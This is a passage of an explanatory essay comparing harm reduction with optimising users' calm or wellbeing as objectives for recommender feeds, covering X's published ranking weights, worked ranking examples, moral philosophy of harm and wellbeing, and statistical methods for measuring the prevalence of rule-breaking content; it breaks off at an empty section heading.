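# Harm reduction versus positive-state optimisation as objectives for recommender systems

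## Two objectives for a ranking system

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a large pool. Social media feeds, video sites, music services and news aggregators all depend on one. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. Most large platforms order items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. Critics have proposed two objectives to replace or correct engagement ranking. Harm reduction aims to lower users' exposure to content classed as harmful. Positive-state optimisation aims to raise a measured good state of the user, such as calm, confidence or satisfaction with life. The two objectives treat many posts the same way, but they differ on posts that are painful without being harmful.

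### From candidates to a feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed in 2026, which makes it a convenient case. According to the documentation from X (2026), the system first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts by strangers that a model retrieves because their numerical profile lies close to the user's. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. A second model then takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, mute its author, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

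score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

A ranking system sorts posts by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the August 2026 version of the code makes about sixty predictions for each of a few thousand candidate posts, then shows 35 of them.

The objective enters through the weights. The model learns the probabilities from data, but someone at the company has to choose the weights, which are numbers in a configuration file. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists the main ones. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, while tapping "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234. Each weight is multiplied by the chance that this particular viewer will take that action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less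 likely than a like. Some readers overlooked this when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If a post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report removes about 0.012.

After summing, the system lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author and cuts the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter. It then sorts the posts and filters out spam, violence and gore.

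### Why engagement, and what critics hold against it

Early recommender systems relied on users' explicit ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held in September 2020, traces this approach to GroupLens, a 1990s system that asked readers of online discussion groups to rate posts with a single keystroke. Netflix began with star ratings. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to behaviour that could be recorded without asking users for ratings, first clicks and purchases, and later a weighted mixture of many actions.

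Platforms also need users to keep coming back, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement improves retention. The paper records what staff from seven large platforms and a group of academics agreed on after a day of discussion. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of engagement, since the ordinary feeds also ranked by many other signals and the chronological ones usually kept some quality filters. But the effects are large, and a company that stops ranking by engagement without a substitute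 can expect people to use its platform considerably less.

The complaint against engagement is that people react to things they do not value. Participants in the same workshop often found that posts with high predicted engagement scored badly on measures of quality, particularly in politics and health. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to the edge of what Facebook permits draw more engagement even when users say afterwards that they disliked them. In a more direct test in 2026, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with two feeds, one of posts from accounts each person followed and one of posts the algorithm selected (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The followed accounts matched users' values reasonably well. The values in posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify correlated negatively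 with users' values, according to the passage quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

A chronological feed is not necessarily safer than a ranked one. In the 2020 experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues also record, chronological ordering raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Both platforms' ordinary rankings included quality signals, and the chronological feed removed these along with the engagement signals. The critics' objection therefore applies better to how signals are weighted than to ranking itself.

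Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers actually want. The people who run a news site want readers to find something worth reading, and a click is a fair sign of that until a system starts selecting for clicks. Headlines that promise more than the article delivers then rise to the top, and clicks increase while readers find less worth reading. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way that fails to achieve, or even damages, what the proxy stood for. Even without bad intent, an optimiser that searches among millions of items will select some that serve the goal poorly, because some of those items score highest. When a publisher writes such headlines on purpose, it is usually called gaming.

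Swapping one proxy for another can help. In 2012, YouTube moved from clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time, and reported fewer clicks at first but better retention later. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warned in *What are you optimizing for?* that a swap can also move the problem somewhere harder to see, because a platform that replaces clicks with time in the app may get less clickbait but more compulsive use. Harm reduction and positive-state optimisation both have this problem, since no platform observes harm or calm directly.

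### The two replacements, written out

Harm reduction comes in two forms. In the first, harm is a penalty. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, give a standard version:

maximise P(click) − λ × P(harm)

Here λ (lambda) is the amount of engagement the platform will give up to avoid one unit of harm. At λ = 0 the formula is just engagement. The modeller chooses what counts as harm. In their paper, the platform never recommends a harmful item, and harm occurs when a user passes over the recommendations and finds something harmful elsewhere. If users' tastes are fixed, penalising that kind of harm doesn't change the best ranking. Most proposals use a simpler definition, in which P(harm) is the probability that a recommended post is itself harmful to the person who sees it.

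In the second form, harm is a limit:

maximise engagement, subject to harmful exposure ≤ c

Harmful exposure is the number or share of views that go to content classed as harmful, and c is the most the platform will tolerate. A fixed penalty and a fixed limit have different effects when the supply of posts changes. During a war or a bitter election, when more of the available posts are harmful, a platform with a fixed penalty per unit of harm lets exposure rise, whereas a platform with a fixed limit holds exposure down however much engagement it loses.

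X's published system has features similar to both. The final filter for violence and gore sets a limit of zero on whole categories. The negative weights on muting and reporting work as penalties, although they penalise the viewer's predicted displeasure, which is only loosely connected with harm, since someone can enjoy a post that harms them and report one that merely contradicts them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that an earlier formula published by Twitter also gave predicted negative feedback a high weight. However, X has kept private the models that estimate whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers cannot learn to evade them, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

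Positive-state optimisation needs a named state, s, and a prediction of how the feed will change it. Item by item, the score of a post is

predicted s if the user sees the post − predicted s if they do not

and the system ranks by that difference, or adds it to engagement with a weight of its own. Over a longer period, the system looks for the policy, meaning the whole rule for choosing posts, that leaves s highest after some weeks. These versions can disagree. A hard conversation may cost someone an evening's calm and leave them more content with their life a month later. An item-by-item score records only the evening.

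Much research uses emotion in recommendation without adopting positive-state optimisation as its objective. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) covers more than 200 studies of systems that take in users' attitudes, emotions or moods, and presents them mainly as a way to improve personalisation. A music service that uses a listener's sadness to predict which song they will play is still optimising plays. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) criticises systems that match content to a user's present mood, because they don't help the user recover from it and may over-serve emotionally charged posts. The paper's alternative is positive-state optimisation in the full sense, because the user's emotional course is part of the aim. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards that build up over many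 steps.

### Three posts

A small example with invented figures shows where the objectives diverge. Engagement is the combined score from the first formula, and calm is the predicted change on some agreed scale.

| Post | Engagement | P(harm) | Change in calm | Engagement − 1 × P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An angry quarrel | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.4 | 0.10 |
| A friend's news of illness | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.3 | 0.18 |
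| A landscape clip | 0.15 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.15 |

Ranking by engagement gives the order quarrel, illness, clip. Adding a harm penalty of weight 1 changes it to illness, clip, quarrel. Ranking by calm gives clip, illness, quarrel. Both replacements put the quarrel last, as most critics of engagement want, but only the harm penalty puts the friend's illness above the clip.

Optimising for calm ranks the news of a friend's illness second of the three posts, but in a real feed it would almost disappear. Every recipe, joke or holiday photo with a calm score above −0.3 ranks ahead of it, and a system choosing 35 posts from a few thousand candidates will easily find 35 of those. Under the harm penalty the same news scores 0.18, and only posts that score higher can displace it. The calm objective does not distinguish between a post that upsets someone for no good reason and one that upsets them because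 their friend is ill. The illness and the quarrel have similar calm scores, −0.3 and −0.4, but differ by a factor of ten on the harm scale.

Mixing calm with engagement makes the result harsher for the friend. With a weight of 0.5 on calm, the clip scores 0.40, the quarrel 0.10 and the news 0.05. The quarrel is only slightly more upsetting than the news and much more engaging, so it moves ahead of the news and stays there until the weight on calm exceeds 1.

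The harm penalty has its own weakness, because it puts the friend's news first only when λ is between about 0.56 and 2.5. Below that range, the quarrel ranks first because of its engagement. Above it, the penalty for even a 2% chance of harm outweighs the news's advantage over the clip, and the order becomes the same as under calm. The ranking also depends heavily on the classifier, the model that supplies P(harm). If it misclassified talk of hospitals as dangerous and scored the news at 0.12 instead of 0.02, then at λ = 1 the news would fall to last place, behind the quarrel.

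A limit on harm gives different results again, depending on whether it applies to each post or to the average across views. Suppose the platform shows one post at a time. If no post may exceed a 0.05 chance of harm, the platform can't show the quarrel, and the news ranks first. If only the average must stay within 0.05, the platform gets the most engagement by showing the quarrel in one view out of six and the news in the other five, which brings the average to exactly 0.05.

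### How the choice came to be posed

The proposal to optimise feeds for how people feel dates back to at least 2019, when Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* argued to effective altruists (people who try to find the most useful ways of doing good) that aligning recommenders with users' values deserved far more work. They estimated that users spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, and that making that time even 1% better would add about a million years of healthy life annually, though one of them expressed very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. Two years later they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

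Their essay includes both objectives and does not treat them as rivals. Better alignment, on their account, includes both a lower risk of strong undesired effects, such as seeing traumatising material, and a recommender that optimises partly for the emotional state a user desires. Their example of the second is software that detects text likely to cause anger and filters it out, which pursues the positive goal by removing content. They recognised that some anger is warranted, and gave the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina and the response to genocide as cases where a partly aligned system might reduce anger that people ought to feel. The friend's illness raises the same problem in private life. They also noted that a company able to reduce users' anger can increase it.

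In 2021, Stray and colleagues reviewed changes that large platforms had made to their recommender systems. They sorted the cases into identifying unwanted content (clickbait, harassment, misinformation) and promoting desirable outcomes (healthier conversation, exposure for little-known artists, users' well-being). The same procedure can serve either objective. Designers identify a problem or goal and define it, people label examples to train a model to recognise it, and the platform adjusts the ranking to show more or less of it. Stray and colleagues were concerned about who identifies the problems, because companies dealt with them one at a time, often after they had spread, and tended to notice first the ones that affected their own designers.

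A year later, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) reported in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that people kept asking why they wrote about "values" rather than "harms", since a recommender that contributes to depression seems more urgent to fix than one that could make users happier. They granted that the distinction is sometimes only verbal. Their main reply was that a ranking system needs more than a list of harms to avoid. A rule that a news feed must not promote falsehoods doesn't determine which true stories it should show. The formulas above have the same gap. On its own, minimising P(harm) gives no reason to prefer a landscape clip to a blank screen, which is why both forms of harm reduction still maximise engagement. Harm reduction therefore still relies on some account of what is good, usually the one already in use. This design argument doesn't settle whether preventing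 harm has a stronger moral claim than promoting good.

Users could also supply the missing account themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people set weights on values such as those in Epstein's survey, and a feed ranked by those weights. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from their engagement-driven feeds. However, the system scores the values a post expresses and does not predict how the reader will feel afterwards, so it is related to positive-state optimisation but is not an example of it.

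In *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) observed that most work on "responsible" recommendation, which covers bias, privacy, misinformation and polarisation, tries to avoid harm rather than produce a benefit. Theirs is an opinion piece, not a count of papers. They described a platform whose algorithm learns that hateful posts attract comments, and which then limits the promotion of such posts to protect its reputation. The system is still designed for engagement, with a correction to reduce harm. They would prefer systems designed from the start mainly for a social benefit. The benefits they have in mind go beyond a user's state of mind to include healthier diets, energy saving and education. They also gave an example of how a positive objective can go wrong. A system that recommends only courses in which a student will probably get good grades may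 end up recommending easy courses, when harder ones would have taught the student more.

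## Whether preventing harm should come before producing good states

A ranking system often has to trade off protecting one person against benefiting another. Philosophers have long debated this kind of trade-off, and many give some priority to preventing harm. Their reasons apply best to recommender systems when the harm is serious and most people would recognise it as harm.

### The case for putting harm first

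Karl Popper argued that public policy should aim to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness, a view called negative utilitarianism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that people who are suffering have a direct claim to help, whereas people who are already doing well have no similar claim to be made happier. He also thought that pain and pleasure don't lie on a single scale, so one person's pleasure can't make up for another's pain.

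Suppose a dieting video slightly pleases a thousand viewers and pushes one viewer with an eating disorder towards a relapse. A platform that adds up pleasures and pains might show the video to all 1,001. In Popper's view, the thousand small pleasures do not offset the relapse at all.

Popper offered little support for the asymmetry between suffering and happiness itself. In a passage that *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* reproduces, he wrote that the point was "not one for rational argument". He also gave practical arguments, which are easier to assess. He thought people agree more easily about misery because they know it from experience, whereas new ways of being happy are theoretical. He also thought policies that pursue happiness tend to lead some people to impose their own "higher" values on others for their own good. A platform that removes only what hurts people avoids some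 of this imposition, since it leaves them to decide what to do with the rest.

Another argument is based on duties. The philosopher Bernard Gert held that morality forbids causing harm but requires people to do good only in special roles, such as a doctor's. Most philosophers accept both duties but treat them differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*. We must not harm anyone, but we have some choice about whom to help. Warren Quinn argued that doing harm requires much stronger justification than merely allowing it (*Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reject that distinction. Among those who accept it, Mogensen and MacAskill have argued that doing good has no comparable special significance, according to *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing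 Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025). If they are right, a platform that causes a relapse can't offset that harm with an equal benefit it caused elsewhere.

These arguments help harm reduction most if showing someone a harmful post counts as doing harm rather than allowing it. The platform may reply that someone else wrote the post and that it only failed to stop it. One test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. A stranger's post, picked by a model from millions of others, would probably never have reached the viewer without the recommender, so on this test the platform does the harm. A post by a friend the viewer follows would have appeared in a chronological feed anyway, so showing it looks more like allowing harm.

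Frances Howard-Snyder's example of an SS officer, Franz, shows why a company can't excuse a harmful recommendation by saying that a rival app would have shown the viewer something just as bad. Franz tortures a man to death, and if he had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the man. But a test that asks whether the harm would have happened without the agent classes Franz as merely allowing the death. The test is therefore unreliable, and philosophers have not agreed on a replacement.

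The case for harm reduction doesn't depend entirely on whether platforms do harm or only allow it. According to one influential account in the beneficence entry, even bystanders have a duty to help when someone risks losing something basic, the bystander's action is needed and likely to work, and the bystander would give up little by helping. Demoting posts that encourage self-harm plausibly meets these conditions, because the platform gives up a little engagement to prevent something grave. Making a contented viewer slightly calmer doesn't meet the first condition, because the viewer isn't at risk of losing anything basic. So harm reduction has the stronger claim when the harm is serious, even if platforms only allow it. The argument gives much less support to demoting every post that might upset somebody.

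### What a harmless feed leaves out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a soul in heaven who must choose between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only a faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster's lasted. The example is an old objection to the idea that pleasure is all that matters, but it also counts against treating harmlessness as enough, since nothing bad ever happens to the oyster. Someone who watches harmless clips for three hours every evening spends nearly 11,000 hours on them in a decade. Measured by harmful exposure alone, the decade would be perfect. (The oyster is not much of an advertisement for calm either.)

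Stray and colleagues note that a widely used set of principles in medical ethics includes doing good as well as avoiding harm. They also note that free expression and safety conflict, so a rule that protects some users may silence others. A frank account of recovering from an eating disorder might distress one reader and persuade another to see a doctor. The penalty formula counts the distress against the post but counts only engagement in its favour, so the system may record very little if the second reader closes the app and rings the doctor.

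Many people also open a feed to feel better. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems*, people increasingly rely on chatbots and social media to manage emotional distress. A system that only avoids making these users feel worse does not give them what they came for.

Alan Cowen, an emotion scientist, wants to build systems around that reason. He has a commercial interest in the idea because he runs Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring emotional expression in faces and voices. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, he asks what people's days would be like if the algorithms they deal with aimed to improve their wellbeing instead of, say, increasing time in an app. A feed with that aim would treat anger as a sign that something is wrong, while an engagement-driven feed treats it as interest.

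In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, Cowen defines happiness as positive emotion in the moment, and wellbeing as that plus satisfaction on looking back. Whichever one chooses, he says, "you measure it the best you can and then you optimize for it". He thinks people value a mixture of emotions that includes love, surprise and awe, not just a single pleasant feeling, and says that watching nothing but cute cat videos would not amount to wellbeing. This answers part of the oyster objection, but not the worry that nothing stops the optimiser from harming whatever the measure leaves out.

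The Hume Initiative, a non-profit that Cowen also directed as of 2022 (Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, *Hume AI with Alan Cowen*, 2022), sets limits that partly address this worry. Its *Measuring Well-being* advises developers to use several measures and to make sure that gains on one do not come from losses on another. Developers may train a system to increase positive emotion on balance, but not by narrowing the range of emotions people feel. Horror at a horror film and sadness at a funeral should not count as failures. The document lists accurate beliefs among the signs of wellbeing and asks developers to test a system's effects experimentally before deploying it. The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* add that only people who have given informed consent should be subject to such systems, and that these people are the best judges of whether being subject to them is good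 for them.

These limits have some commercial force, because Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* require commercial applications of its software to follow the Initiative's rules. They also change the objective from maximising a good state to maximising it within limits on lost variety, false belief and missing consent. This has the same mathematical form as maximising engagement with a cap on harmful exposure. Anyone who accepts the limits therefore accepts that preventing some harms comes before producing the good state.

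### What calm is worth

Whether calm is a sensible target depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, and the earlier example of a friend's news of illness helps test each.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured an experience by its duration and intensity, which is roughly what a platform could try to log. Calm counts as far as it is pleasant, as do excitement and laughter, so a hedonist has no reason to single out calm. Upsetting news from a friend lowers wellbeing unless it leads to something better, such as a visit that both people enjoy. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are also better in kind, so that no quantity of simple pleasure equals that of reading Shakespeare. On his view, a total of calm minutes would leave out the most important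 property of a pleasure, which is its quality.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) stresses that the fulfilment itself matters, not the feeling of fulfilment. Someone who wants to know when their friends are in trouble is therefore better off seeing a friend's bad news, even if it ruins the evening. A feed that hides it makes them worse off even if they never find out. On this view, calm is good for people who want it, and what a person wants can change during the day, so a feed optimised for calm may suit a tired nurse at midnight but not at noon.

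Objective-list theories say that some things, perhaps friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement (absorption in an activity, not clicks), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Calm might belong on such a list, but the friend's news would score well under relationships. However, somebody has to write the list, and Popper's complaint about imposing higher values applies to whoever does.

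None of the three supports calm as the one target for everybody. Hedonism comes closest, but the standard argument against it is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, all convincing but none real. If only experience matters, plugging in would make your life better, yet most people dislike the idea. According to the Happier Lives Institute, the main reason they give is that they want to do things, not merely seem to do them. The New Statesman (2025) recalls that Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", and adds that we value being kind, not just the experience of being a kind person.

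A feed could come close to this with existing technology. Suppose a platform raises users' confidence by having software accounts praise their posts. The users would feel liked, and a survey would show it. But if being liked matters as well as feeling liked, the platform has given them only the feeling.

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains why people refuse the experience machine. If so, their refusal is weaker evidence of what they value, and the objection to hedonism loses force. But the same bias should make people who already have a soothing feed reluctant to give it up, so their contentment would be poor evidence that the feed is good for them. Desire theories may not be an easy alternative to hedonism, since Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*,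 questions the usual assumption that the machine refutes only hedonism.

### When calm and confidence do not fit

Emotions can be fitting or unfitting as well as pleasant or unpleasant. Fear fits when there is danger, and grief fits when there has been a loss. If a wildfire is five kilometres from a user's house, optimising their feed for calm would favour ranking the evacuation notice last. Vendrov and Nixon raised the same problem about anger after Hurricane Katrina. The standard of fit does not justify engagement-driven feeds, though, because forty posts about the fire would be far too many for a user on another continent who can do nothing about it.

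The natural fix is to aim for calm only when there is no good reason for alarm, but the system then has to judge whether such a reason exists. Measurements of the user's face or voice can't settle that, so the system has to know about the fire. The Hume Initiative includes accurate beliefs, which it defines as agreement with facts that have near-universal scientific or expert backing. This helps with settled questions, but few facts about a fire have such backing in its first hour.

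Confidence has the same problem, but it is easier to quantify. Suppose one student has a 50% chance of passing an exam but believes it is 90%, while another has a 90% chance but believes it is 50%. More confidence may help the second student sleep, but it may stop the first from revising. A system that rewards rising confidence treats both changes as equally good. A better target would be a smaller gap between the results students expect and the results they get, but the platform would need to know those results as well as how confident students feel.

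### Harm needs a definition too

Popper's examples of misery were poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease. Lists of online harms are broader. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks". The Panoptykon Foundation's *Fixing Recommender Systems* explains that these include negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, civic discourse and mental wellbeing. Identifying what damages civic discourse is hard without some idea of what good civic discourse would be. Because the list includes mental wellbeing, the disputes over calm also apply to harm reduction.

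Every's *Recommendation Algorithms Are Good, Sort Of* describes a case that tests Popper's claim about agreement. YouTube's recommendations led one person, Jake, away from the Mormon church and another, Megan, into a religion, and as far as the author knows neither regrets it. A devout Mormon may think the videos endangered Jake's soul, and a committed atheist may think Megan fell for a cult, so each would class as harmful what the other might call a benefit. Similar disputes arise in medicine, even though doctors have far better information about their patients than a classifier has about its users. According to the beneficence entry, reasonable patients differ over what harms them, and whether a doctor does harm or good by helping a dying patient to die may depend on the patient.

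People agree most readily about severe harms. Almost nobody defends showing a fourteen-year-old content that encourages self-harm. Popper's argument from agreement is strong in such cases and supports a firm limit. It is much weaker for content that is offensive, one-sided or merely depressing.

The priority also cannot be absolute. If no amount of good could outweigh any harm, λ in the penalty formula would be infinite, and even the friend's news would be too risky to show. Hardly anyone wants that. Anyone who sets λ to a finite value is weighing harms against goods, and needs a view about both.

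### Choosing for users and choosing with them

Harm reduction respects users' freedom more than positive-state optimisation does, as its defenders often say, but only for some harms. The beneficence entry defines paternalism as intentionally overriding a person's known preferences to benefit them or protect them from harm, so either objective can be paternalistic. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform may, or even must, stop someone with an eating disorder from seeing dieting videos they have asked to see, if research shows that such videos make these disorders worse. The platform would first have to infer the disorder, and Stray and colleagues warn that privacy is a reason not to infer illnesses.

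Virtually everyone who accepts paternalism sets at least four conditions. The person must be at risk of a substantial harm or the loss of a benefit, the intervention must be likely to work, its benefits must outweigh its risks, and no gentler measure would work. The dieting case might meet these conditions, though asking the user first would often be gentler than silently removing the videos. An intervention to make someone slightly calmer would almost certainly not meet them if that person is already well and has asked for something else.

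Often, however, users have expressed no preference about the posts that a system moves up or down, so the definition of paternalism doesn't apply. The worry then is manipulation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, typically by exploiting their ignorance or biases such as a focus on the short term. By this definition, raising someone's mood can be as manipulative as lowering it, because what matters is how the influence works. In the same article, the historian Rebecca Lemov recalls a 2014 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without their knowledge and, judging by their behaviour, slightly shifted their moods, in some cases for the better.

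Sunstein is also known, with Richard Thaler, for defending "nudges", which steer people towards goals they supposedly already hold without taking options away. A platform might describe a calm feed in those terms. The beneficence entry objects that what informed and competent people choose is generally the best evidence of what they value, so a planner should be slow to set it aside for some hidden preference. But a tap on an angry post at one in the morning is hardly an informed choice about what sort of feed to have. A setting the user picks in advance is closer to one. If someone switches on a "quiet evening" mode and can switch it off, the system is pursuing a state the user asked for. If the company decides everybody should be calmer and adjusts the weights without telling them, Sunstein's objection and the Hume Initiative's requirement of consent both apply, even if the feed shows exactly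 the same posts.

Asking users what they want to see is of little use if the system ignores their answers. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* cites a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked for less distressing medical content more than 100 times and kept receiving it. The article also describes Bluesky, a social network where users can switch to feed algorithms built by outsiders. However, users' satisfaction with a control is weak evidence that it works. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that fake controls can make users more satisfied, and that users may fail to notice large effects of real ones.

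Individual choice also leaves out the other people a feed affects. A user who asks for calm may stop seeing reports of a flood, which is a loss to the flooded town as well. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Recommending With, Not For* that the people a recommender affects should help design it, including creators and people in the news. They argue that a company's designers currently tend to choose the goal and the tests, while users take part mainly as subjects whose clicks determine which version is chosen. Their model is participatory design, which grew out of Scandinavian trade unions' efforts to give workers a say over workplace technology. This approach would let users and others affected by feeds help decide, before anyone trains a model, whether calm should be a goal and what counts as harm.

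The proposal answers Popper's complaint better than a company's choice of values does, because the people who live with the values help to choose them. But it has not yet been tested on a platform with a billion users, and Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that the field has few working examples. A global feed also lacks the fairly clear membership of a workplace. If Jake and his former congregation both took part, they would still disagree about the videos, and the group would need a rule for deciding between them.

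## Measuring harmful exposure and measuring wellbeing

Once someone has decided what counts as harm, or which good state to aim for, a platform has to measure it. Large platforms can estimate quite precisely how many views go to posts that break their rules, but they know far less about how posts affect the people who see them. This gap affects both objectives, but it affects positive-state optimisation more because that objective aims only at a state of the user.

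### Counting views of rule-breaking posts

Counts of removed posts are a poor guide to what users saw. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found more than 97% before any user complained. According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, the company's own researchers estimated in leaked documents that it dealt with only three to five percent of the hate speech on the platform. Facebook disputed the criticism, but both figures could be true. If a site has 100 hateful posts and its software finds and removes four, the software has found 100% of the removed posts, but users can still see the other 96.

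Platforms therefore also publish prevalence, the estimated share of views that went to rule-breaking content, based on a random sample of views. Because they sample views rather than posts, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to appear in the sample than a post with one. Facebook (2019) compared the method to sampling air for pollutants. Reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, label the sampled views. Sometimes two reviewers label the same view and a third breaks ties. Meta publishes a range that allows for sampling error, but for the rarest violations it finds too few cases to give a range, so it publishes only an upper limit.

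Rarity is the main statistical problem. If 0.05% of views go to bullying, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about five of them, and chance could easily make it two or nine. Meta's partial remedy is to sample more heavily where violations are more common, for example in groups. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more thorough version, which the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year:

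1. For each post, the system takes the day's number of views and a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models.
2. It draws a sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking post some chance.
3. A language model labels each sampled post as violating or not, following a policy description that human experts have reviewed.
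4. The system undoes the lopsided sampling by dividing each post's views by its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = Σ (views of violating posts ÷ chance) / Σ (views of all sampled posts ÷ chance)

Suppose a site has 1,000 posts with equal views. Ten have a risk score of 0.9 and all break the rules, while the other 990 have a score of 0.1 and are harmless. Each risky post is nine times as likely to enter the sample, so a sample of 108 will contain on average nine risky posts and 99 harmless ones. The raw share of violations is then 8.3%, while the true share is 1%. Counting each risky post as a ninth of a post corrects this, because the nine risky posts then count as one out of a weighted total of 100.

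At Pinterest, sampling by risk score raised the share of sampled posts that broke a rule six- to elevenfold, which gives a more precise estimate for the same number of labels. But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, the range of estimates became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result. An outdated score is a smaller problem. In another simulation, a badly degraded score widened the range by 63% but left the estimate almost exactly right on average, so Pinterest can estimate how many violations its safety models missed even when those models are inaccurate.

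Language-model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones and arrive within a day, so Pinterest can measure the prevalence of harmful content daily, while platforms used to measure it monthly or quarterly. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can detect a change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5% within a policy area from one week to the next. Outsiders can't check the prevalence levels because Pinterest keeps them confidential.

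### Correcting for wrong labels

When violations are rare, even a very accurate labeller can give a badly wrong total. Two rates describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of violating views that it labels as violating, and specificity is the share of harmless views that it labels as harmless. Suppose that true prevalence is 0.2%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.5%. Of 100,000 views, 200 are violating and the labeller catches 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 99,800 harmless views, which is 499. Apparent prevalence is then

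0.90 × 0.002 + 0.005 × 0.998 = 0.00679, or 0.68%

This estimate is more than three times the true value, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged views are harmless. Missed violations distort the estimate much less here because they can lower it by at most the 10% that the labeller misses, whereas false alarms come from the huge pool of harmless views.

If the error rates are known, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests recovers the true figure:

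true prevalence = (apparent prevalence − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

= (0.00679 − 0.005) ÷ (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.00179 ÷ 0.895 = 0.002, or 0.2%

The corrected figure depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the platform put that rate at 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the formula would give 0.09%, and at 0.4% it would give 0.31%. Humans would have to check about 19,000 harmless views to estimate the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, and even then the result could lie anywhere between 0.09% and 0.31%. An equally large error in sensitivity would barely change the corrected figure.

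Uncorrected figures also hide progress. If the platform in the example halved true prevalence to 0.1%, apparent prevalence would fall only from 0.68% to 0.59%, so the halving would look like a 13% reduction. Dobi and colleagues report uncorrected figures while the false-alarm rate is small and correct them when it exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 74% of measured prevalence. They add that their labeller's false alarms are mostly borderline posts and rarely innocent ones, so an inflated figure is still some indication of what users are putting up with.

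### Harm that breaks no rule

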